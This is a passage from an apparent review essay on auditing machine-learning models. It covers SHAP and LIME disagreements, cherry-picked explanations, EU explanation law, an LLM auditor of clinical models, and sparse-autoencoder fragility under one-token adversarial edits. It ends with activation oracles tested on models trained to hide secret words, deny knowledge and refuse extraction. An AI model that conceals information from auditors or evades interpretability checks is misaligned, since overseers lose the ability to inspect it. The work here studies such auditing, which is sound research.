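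$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Twenty features form about a million possible sets $S$, so the software usually samples them or uses a shortcut that works for a particular type of model.

### Two answers about a protected trait

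Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in the unknown features from other people's records. The *marginal* variant draws them from all records, while the *conditional* variant draws them only from records that match the known features.

Suppose a lender's model outputs $x_1$, which is 1 if the applicant works full time and 0 otherwise. The model ignores $x_2$, which is 1 for men and 0 for women. In the lender's data, the two are always equal, and half of the applicants have a 1 for both. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same function and data in their argument about the variants. For an applicant at $(1, 1)$, the expected outputs are:

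| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The variants differ only in the third row. When the auditor knows only that the applicant is a man, the marginal variant fills in working hours from everyone's records, half of which have a 0. The conditional variant uses only men's records, which all have a 1. In the marginal column, revealing working hours ($x_1$) adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so working hours scores 0.5 and sex scores 0. In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25.

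An audit with the marginal variant would therefore report that sex played no part, and an audit with the conditional variant would report that it accounted for half of the score. Both calculations are correct. Comparing three models that give the same output for every real applicant shows what each variant can detect:

| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (uses only working hours) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
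| $x_2$ (uses only sex) | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_1 x_2$ (uses both) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The conditional variant can't show whether a model uses sex, because it gives the same report for a model that ignores sex as for one that uses only sex. The marginal variant distinguishes the two models, but only by running them on part-time men and full-time women, who never occur in the data. A real model has not been trained on such people, so its output for them may be partly accidental.

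Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but to make it easier to compute, they assumed that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal average. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right definition, because it measures what happens to the output when somebody changes an input. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

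Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP scores depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP scores, and changed up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more, so it would be more useful to someone who wants to know what to change. In a second model, which predicted deaths from health survey data, the conditional variant gave body mass index a score even though the model didn't use it. Chen and colleagues think this can be useful when a lender removes a sensitive trait but the model reconstructs it from other features, because the conditional variant can still give the trait a score.

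The marginal variant therefore suits a claim that the model does not use a trait, and the conditional variant suits a search for features that stand in for the trait. But the conditional variant can't prove that the model uses a stand-in, because its scores also reflect correlations that don't come from the model. An auditor who wants to know whether women get fewer loans can simply compare approval rates. Researchers still disagree about which variant to use, according to *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024). They should at least state which one they used, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist that would require this.

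### When two reports disagree

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

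The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of model. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model computes risk as $2 \times$ missed payments $+\ 1 \times$ debt, with both features measured from the average. An applicant has an average number of missed payments and debt 1.5 above average. A LIME report that gives slopes ranks missed payments first, with a slope of 2 compared with 1 for debt. SHAP multiplies each slope by the applicant's distance from the average, so missed payments get 0 and debt gets 1.5. Missed payments have more weight in the model, but they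 don't explain why this applicant's risk is above average.

Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account. On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which also reports slopes. Gradient × input, which multiplies slopes by the input, agreed strongly with integrated gradients, which multiplies them by the input's distance from a reference. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

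LIME and SHAP measure different things, but that doesn't fully explain why they disagree. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's scores for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeated runs. Neither the model nor the case had changed, so the variation came from the tools. In the credit-risk model of *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two tools agreed on eight of the ten most important features overall, but the feature that LIME ranked first, owning a home, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

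Data scientists have no agreed way to settle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 users and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, users either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Using one method throughout doesn't remove the problem, because two models can make the same decision for different reasons. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP rankings for pairs of models that had given the same person the same label, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5. On census data, sex was among the top three features of a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, but not of a model built from decision trees. SHAP may have described both models correctly. A company's choice of model therefore affects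 which reasons it will have to report.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that tools such as LIME and SHAP are useful when a developer is debugging a model and wants the true explanation. They argue that the same tools are "trivial or harmful" when, for example, a bank has refused a loan and wants an explanation that the applicant can't use against it.

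One argument starts from the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Somebody has to choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the data it is compared with, and several options are defensible for each. If a bank makes these choices, it can pick the combination that suits it without breaking any rule, and nobody can prove the result wrong. Developers can also deliberately build models that look fair when examined with these tools.

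Bordt and colleagues show how much room each choice leaves:

- **Method.** They explained one person's predicted income with four methods. One version of SHAP gave a large score to age, while DiCE, which searches for changes that would reverse a decision, put most weight on capital gains.
- **Explanation.** DiCE found more than 100 different sets of changes for every applicant in a credit dataset. Fewer than half of those that worked for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression.
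- **Model.** Two models of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed.
- **Comparison data.** In an artificial example with two groups, comparing a person with their own group instead of everyone moved almost all of the importance from one feature to the other.

The choice of comparison data is easy to overlook. If a lender uses marginal SHAP to explain its decisions about women and compares them only with other women, the score for sex is exactly zero for any model, because replacing an applicant's sex with a value from the comparison data never changes it. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the comparison data.

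In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained a breast cancer classifier on the real diagnoses and then on random ones. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 36%, but the SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. The researchers judged this by eye from example charts and did not measure the similarity, so the result is only suggestive.

They then ask what an examiner gains from the bank's explanation. To check that the explanation reflects how the model works, the examiner must be able to query the model. But with that access, the examiner can test directly whether, say, equally qualified men and women get the same answer, and no longer needs the explanation.

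Like the direct tests that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, this works only for a flaw that somebody suspects, and nobody would have thought to test the newsgroup classifier for the word "Posting". But that limitation is a reason for examiners to run LIME or SHAP themselves, with their own settings. Bordt and colleagues also say that what matters is who designs the test. The argument doesn't help an individual applicant, who usually can't query anything and has only the bank's account.

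### What EU law requires

Bordt and colleagues, writing while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, found that EU law imposed no general duty to explain decisions. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions and lets them contest the result. It mentions a right to an explanation only in a non-binding recital. The draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but gave the people affected no comparable right.

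Article 86 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision that significantly affects them. The right covers credit scoring but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, which excludes many clinical models. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them by up to 16 months.

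In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to an authority or court, which decides what she may see.

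The last rule partly addresses Bordt and colleagues' objection, because someone other than the company can look at the details. The standard for the explanation itself doesn't address it, because if more than 100 changes would have reversed a refusal, a lender can truthfully name any one of them and leave out the rest.

### Models that people can read

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black-box models with separate explanations. She argued that developers should instead use models people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or point scores. She reasoned that an explanation can't be completely faithful to the black box, because if it were, it would be the same model and nobody would need the original. An organisation that uses both also has to deal with possible errors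 in either the model or the explanation.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate than black boxes, at least on tabular data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is a model that uses three rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It is about as accurate as the commercial COMPAS score. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

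The evidence on accuracy is mixed but fairly favourable to her. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained four kinds of model on data from a large stroke trial to predict death within six months. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Logistic regression scored 0.794, as did an explainable boosting machine, which draws each feature's effect as a curve. Boosted trees scored 0.792 and a neural network 0.789. But on Thackshanaramana's 24 datasets, logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time and the best tree-based model 82.7%. All of these models used default settings, and logistic regression is only one of the readable designs.

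Other objections concern what readability achieves. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments whose mechanism nobody understood, and that doctors should care more about careful tests of a model's accuracy than about how it works. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing the models' mistakes. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no study that had tested this with a developer who had something to hide. Such a developer could still choose among many readable models of similar accuracy.

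Rudin's first premise also supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, "the model ignores sex" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Her case is strongest for the models in this section, where a readable alternative is often nearly as accurate and an auditor could inspect it directly instead of arguing about SHAP variants.

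### Auditing clinical models by queries alone

A hospital that already has a black box can instead test it directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested whether a language model can do this. They used 8 clean models of stroke outcomes and made 24 copies, each with one of three types of planted flaw. Some copies underestimated risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay.

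The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It didn't know which of the 32 models had flaws, and its only tool could run code and return the audited model's predictions for any invented patient. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models (96%). All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Because repeated runs on the same model always agreed, the 95% interval of 80% to 99% is based on the 24 flawed models rather than the 72 runs.

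False alarms were the main weakness. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. Across all runs, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, and 15% of all checkable reports described something that a program could not find in the model.

A report of "some problem" is therefore almost worthless by itself. If 10% of models have a flaw, such a report raises the probability that a model is flawed only to about 11%. The order in which Astra lists problems is more informative. It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, while on clean models the first problem passed the check in only 6 of 24 runs. An auditor who checks just the first problem, and counts it only if it passes, would raise the probability from 10% to about 30%.

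A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, but Astra's prompt also listed those kinds, so the test doesn't show how well a language model finds kinds of flaw that its prompt doesn't mention.

Astra also correctly reported relationships that the models had learned from noise. Of the 601 unexpected relationships it listed in the clean models, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of features.

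Access to the weights made little difference. Liu and Yang repeated the audit on the two clean neural networks with their weights loaded in the calculator, and asked Astra to write a simpler formula that reproduced each network. The formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs with the weights and 94.7% without them.

The companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), compared audits with and without access to the weights, using networks with planted flaws and simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. One network had learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra found this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without. On a network without the bias, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none in three without.

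The weights were much less useful to Astra without a calculator. When the prompt contained only the weights, it found every planted relationship in networks of 353 weights, but in networks of 3,457 weights it found one type of relationship in only one of three runs. With the calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs on networks of up to 38,401 weights, whether or not it could see the weights.

These models have between 11 and 25 inputs, mostly with simple effects, so an auditor with a calculator can explore almost everything they do. The weights determine those same predictions, so examining them adds little. The result does not apply to the benchmarks for auditing language models, because a language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, and a flaw may appear with only a few of them.

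## Sparse autoencoders whose labels change while the model's meaning holds

Auditors can't test a language model on every input, so they want to read what it represents from its activations. Single activations rarely help because most respond to many unrelated things. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), by contrast, have readable labels. But changing one word of a sentence can change a large share of the active features even when the sentence is still about the same thing, and it is hard to tell whether the model or the SAE is responsible.

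### How a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which represents each token (a word or piece of a word) with 4,096 numbers at each layer. At the last layer, the model uses these numbers to choose among more than 128,000 possible next tokens, so there are too few for each token to have its own. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, models instead give each concept a direction in the space of activations, and use more directions than the space has dimensions. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap.

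Suppose concept $i$ has the direction $v_i$, of length 1, and is active with strength $a_i$. The activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and reading off concept $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum on the right is *interference* from other active concepts. For example, three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair an overlap of −0.5. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. If the second and third are both active with strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works well as long as few concepts are active at once.

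An SAE tries to undo the packing with its encoder and decoder:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes a score for every feature, and $\phi$ sets most of the scores to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ highest scores, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps each score that exceeds its feature's own threshold. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength in $z$. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features, for example by minimising $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active.

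An SAE learns its features without a predefined list of concepts. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it.

### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how steady these lists are in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026. They used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their texts came from four datasets: harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and texts about art and science. They measured how alike two lists are by the *concept overlap ratio*,

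$$\frac{|\mathcal{I}_k(z_1) \cap \mathcal{I}_k(z_2)|}{k},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features. If each text has 100 features on its list and 30 of them appear on both, the overlap is 30%.

For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, the experiment used 200 pairs of unrelated texts whose overlap was below 30%, or 35% for the smallest model. One token of the first text was then replaced, or one was added at the end, with a search used to find the token that had the largest effect on the SAE's output. This was repeated for every position in the text, and the results were averaged.

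Changing one token reduced the overlap between the text's feature list and its original list to roughly 20–30%, about as low as the overlap between unrelated texts, which was below 30% before any change. When the search instead targeted the features of a particular unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. Li and colleagues could also turn most of the individual features they selected on or off, including about 90% of those they tried to turn off. They failed only with the features that were least active to begin with, many of which probably never respond to anything.

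The list can change even when nobody is searching for a harmful token. Li and colleagues asked another language model for 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, the lists for these versions overlapped with the original list by 66% to 73%, depending on the SAE. However, the synonyms never switched any of the selected single features.

These two results are compatible because the selected features were extreme cases. Li and colleagues tried to switch off the most active features and switch on the least active ones. The overlap ratio counts every feature on the list equally, so a weak feature that drops from place 100 to place 101 lowers the ratio as much as the loss of the strongest one. An auditor who looks only at the strongest features of ordinary text therefore faces less risk from a change of wording than you would expect from the 30% figure, but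 this doesn't help if the audited company supplies the text.

### Whether the model or the SAE changed

To find out where the fragility lies, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations for each dataset. It detected the main topic of the original texts at least 90% of the time. They then ran it on 600 altered texts and calculated how much more often it missed the topic, in percentage points:

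| What the probe detects | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business news | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Art or humanities | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The activations still encoded the topic, but most of the features the SAE listed had changed. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks barely altered the model's internal representations. If they are right, the changed list reflects fragility in the SAE.

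The probe is too coarse to support that conclusion. It computes $w \cdot h + b$ for a single direction $w$, so a change $\Delta$ in the activations changes its output only by $w \cdot \Delta$. A change in a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so the activations could move a long way before the probe missed a topic.

If the headline "Airline shares rise after merger" becomes "Brewery shares rise after merger", it is still business news, so the probe gives the same output. But an accurate SAE would switch off a feature for air travel and switch on one for beer. One token is a tenth to a fifth of a typical headline in the experiment, so changes of this size are likely.

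A fairer test would check the features that changed. If the air-travel feature switches off, an auditor can train a probe for air travel on texts that don't come from the SAE. If the probe still detects air travel in the activations, the error is in the SAE. If it doesn't, the model has changed and the SAE's output correctly reflects the change.

A second check gives Li and colleagues' conclusion some support. They asked the models to summarise the original and altered texts, and the new token rarely appeared in the summaries. That makes it less likely that the token changed what the models took the texts to be about, although a summary of a short text leaves out most details anyway.

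The case against the SAE also depends on how much meaning a token carries. Li and colleagues assume that the difference in meaning $d_c$ between two texts is roughly proportional to $d_x$, the number of tokens someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other:

$$L_1\,d_x \;\le\; d_c \;\le\; L_2\,d_x, \qquad L_1, L_2 > 0.$$

This doesn't hold for language in general. "The meeting starts at noon" and "We begin at twelve o'clock" mean almost the same but share hardly any words, so $L_1$ has to be close to zero. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so $L_2$ has to be large, and the formula then allows a one-token change to alter the meaning a great deal. The search makes this worse because it looks for the token with the largest effect on the features, even if that token changes the meaning. In all three models, the probe's missed detections rose most for sentiment,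 which is the topic a single word can most easily reverse.

Synonyms avoid most of this problem, so the 30% loss is better evidence against the SAE than the adversarial results. But some features detect wording and should change when it does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) selected the features that looked most like reasoning features, then took the tokens that most activated them and inserted those into texts without reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens alone.

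If a feature labelled "logical reasoning" actually detects the word "therefore", it will switch off when a writer uses "so" instead. The encoder has responded correctly to a change of wording, and the label is wrong, as with the "trainers" feature in the random network. An auditor who reads only the labels will see tool fragility whether the label or the encoder is at fault, because the labels indicate a change in reasoning when there was none. Correcting the label fixes the first problem, but a faulty encoder has to be retrained.

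### Features at the edge of the list

Some of the instability comes from the SAE itself. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ keeps only the feature with the maximum score. If two features score 1.00 and 0.99, it lists only the first. If replacing a word with a synonym changes the scores to 0.99 and 1.00, it lists only the second, so the two lists share no features even though the model's activations have hardly changed.

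Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated each feature's *sensitivity*, the chance that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. Features active on at least half of all inputs nearly always stayed active, but rare features, active on 0.5–5% of inputs, often didn't.

The number of features the SAE may keep, $k$, mattered most. When Huang and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497. A longer list reaches further down the ranking, where many features have nearly equal scores and easily change places. Over the same range, the widest SAE's reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so a developer who chose $k$ to reconstruct the activations most accurately would get a less stable list.

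After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. Huang and colleagues also looked at 49 cases in which a rare feature had dropped out of a list of 128. Half of these features still ranked 158th or higher, out of 12,288. In such cases the score changes little and the list changes mainly because of the cutoff, which is tool fragility. An auditor can guard against this by also checking the scores just below the cutoff.

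The size of the problem varies by model. Rare features had a sensitivity of 0.93–0.99 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only about 0.65 in Gemma-2-9B. Huang and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising the SAE during training when a paraphrase pushes an active feature below its nearest competitors. On new texts, the penalty raised the sensitivity of GPT-2's rare features from 0.467 to 0.555. It gained less than two points on Qwen and nothing on Gemma. All these sensitivities come from activations averaged over a whole text. Huang and colleagues also point out that some rare features may rightly respond to wording that a paraphrase removes.

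Other SAEs besides TopK have this problem too. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. Many features with clear labels did not activate on the new texts, although human raters confirmed that the texts were similar. In seven SAE variants, average sensitivity fell as width increased. Huang and colleagues found that width had little effect on GPT-2 once they held $k$ fixed, and a small effect on Gemma, where quadrupling the width lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.672 to 0.647.

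This edge effect probably explains part of the 30% loss from synonyms, since the overlap ratio cuts every list off at $k$ even when the SAE has no such limit. It can't explain how Li and colleagues switched off strongly active features by changing one token. Those features are far above the cutoff, and their scores are fixed weighted sums of the activations, so the activations must have moved. Either they moved a lot, and the SAE reflected a large change in the model, or the encoder's weights are so large that a small movement was enough. Comparing the movement with the usual distance between the activations for two unrelated texts would help distinguish these explanations.

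### Superposition as a common cause

If one token can move the activations that far, the model itself has a weakness, possibly because of superposition. On ordinary text, interference between concepts stays small because few are active, but an attacker can increase it by slightly activating many concepts at once. Suppose 1,000 concepts each overlap with a target concept by 0.02, about the typical overlap of two random directions in Gemma-2-2B. Raising the strength of each by 0.05 adds $1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 1$ to the target's reading, as much as if the target were fully active.

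*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed a link between superposition and vulnerability to attack, and found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable when superposition formed. Superposition is also the main reason that activations are hard to read without an SAE. If superposition causes both problems, the models that most need an SAE are also the easiest to attack.

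Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 activations. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, while adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

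The result for ResNet-18 is weaker than the results for the small networks. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not whether superposition affects robustness. They also measured superposition indirectly, and their result has another possible explanation. A robust classifier may ignore fine textures, and activations that carry less detail are easier to reconstruct however the network arranges them.

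Stevinson and colleagues make a more limited claim, that superposition is enough to create the weakness but not necessary for it. They built small classifiers and controlled how much the classes overlapped. None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when each class had its own dimension. When the classes had to share dimensions, the attacks found by a standard search closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97.

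In larger image classifiers for ten classes, the prediction worked well only under strong compression. When the network had to pass all its information through two dimensions before its final step, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Most real networks contain some superposition, but this result gives little reason to think that it dominates when a network has dimensions to spare.

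*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) reports direct evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis. If superposition were what makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should always reduce it. The paper uses SAEs to estimate how many features a network effectively represents. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Larger networks were more likely to gain features, and smaller ones to lose them.

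This may be compatible with what Gorton and Lewis saw in ResNet-18. Their version had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a hard task for a fairly small network, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction in that situation. Elimadi's robust copy of GPT-2 also had fewer active features than the ordinary one. But both measures rely on SAEs, so a change in how well the SAE fits the network could be mistaken for a change in the network.

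Superposition is therefore probably one cause of adversarial weakness, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause in large models. Even if it weakens both a model and its SAE, the two may not fail on the same inputs. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that adversarial inputs transfer only partly, and unequally, between models with and without an SAE inserted.

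### Choosing an SAE by its score

Developers use SAEBench, a standard set of quality scores, to compare SAEs. An auditor might reasonably ask for an SAE that scores well on it. Chanin (2026) tested six of these scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, presented at ICML, and concluded that two of them should not be used.

Targeted Probe Perturbation trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then deletes the SAE features that matter most to one probe and checks whether only that probe becomes less accurate. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, trained for instance on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after deleting the features linked to gender.

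Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation scores both got worse during training when the test deleted 500 features, so an SAE that had learned almost nothing scored better than a finished one. Chanin also used artificial activations built from known features, which made it possible to construct a perfect SAE. The perfect SAE scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. At the standard setting, Targeted Probe Perturbation scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely the SAEs matched the true features.

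The scores also differ widely in how much they depend on chance. Chanin ran each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds:

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Quality of the labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

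On Targeted Probe Perturbation, one SAE has to score almost twice as high as another before a single run of each shows a real difference. Label scores vary much less between runs, but Heap and colleagues found that this kind of score was about as high for a random network as for a trained one.

The most reliable of the six tests, shown in the first row, checks whether a few features are enough to recognise a known concept. It could distinguish very different SAEs but was poor at distinguishing variants of one design, which is the comparison developers usually make. Chanin could check it against the truth only on artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model.

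None of the six scores measures whether a feature persists when the wording changes. Huang and colleagues' ordinary and repaired SAEs for GPT-2 had nearly the same reconstruction error and the same share of features in use, and only the sensitivity test distinguished them. The test needs only a set of paraphrases and one run of the model on them, so an auditor could require it for any SAE a company submits.

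The auditor should also ask how many SAEs the company trained. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose which found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A company that trained several could therefore submit the one with the most favourable labels.

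## Activation oracles: when the tool is a copy of the model

An auditor can question an *activation oracle* about a model's activations and get answers, all in plain English, rather than having to work out what a sparse autoencoder's feature labels mean together. But the oracle is itself a language model, usually a copy of the audited model with some extra training, so it may miss what the auditor most needs to find.

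### How an oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four language models. To question a *subject*, the model under inspection, someone runs it on a text and records its activations at one layer. The oracle's prompt contains the question and a placeholder for each recorded token. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders:

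$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $v_i$ is the subject's activation for token $i$ and $h_i$ is the oracle's. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so the oracle receives the direction of $v_i$ but not its original length. The oracle then processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

The oracle starts as a copy of the original model. Training keeps the copied weights fixed and adjusts an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, using about a million questions with known answers. Some questions are about instructions the original model received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are about whether a film review is positive, or which words came just before or after the recorded tokens. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, training takes about 10 hours on one high-end chip.

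All the training activations came from the original models. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on versions of those models that had learned secrets through further training. Some of these models play the game *Taboo*, giving hints about a word but never stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that follow encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method 52%. The oracle also beat earlier white-box methods on models that had learned the user's gender and denied knowing it. The best black-box method did better than the oracle on one of these three tasks.

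### Whose knowledge an answer contains

An oracle has knowledge of its own, so a right answer may not have come from the subject's activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They found that some standard tests of such tools don't require privileged information.

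One test uses a text that mentions a country and asks for its currency. Across six tasks of this type, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to describe its own activations was right 64% of the time, as was the ordinary model, which got the text and no activations. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary model was more accurate, at 68% to 61%. Li and colleagues could also reconstruct much of the text from the activations, so a tool could answer by recovering the text and then using what it already knows about currencies. When they gave the describing model knowledge that the subject model lacked, it often answered from that knowledge. An auditor could then attribute to the subject model a belief that only the tool has.

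Secret words avoid this problem if the text doesn't give them away. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that without activations, the oracle's input is identical for every secret. With 20 possible words, it could then be right at most one time in 20.

### An oracle that learned to miss the secret

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) used the word game to test whether training an oracle on a subject's activations makes it better at inspecting that subject. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. *Cooperative* subjects gave hints without stating the word, while *strict* subjects also learned to refuse attempts to extract it.

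They then compared three types of oracle, all adapters on the original Qwen3-8B trained on the same questions. The types differed only in which model supplied the training activations: the original Qwen3-8B, the same kind of subject as the one under test, or subjects with a different secret.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each oracle named the exact word, averaged over the five words. The subjects were cooperative and trained only on the word game.

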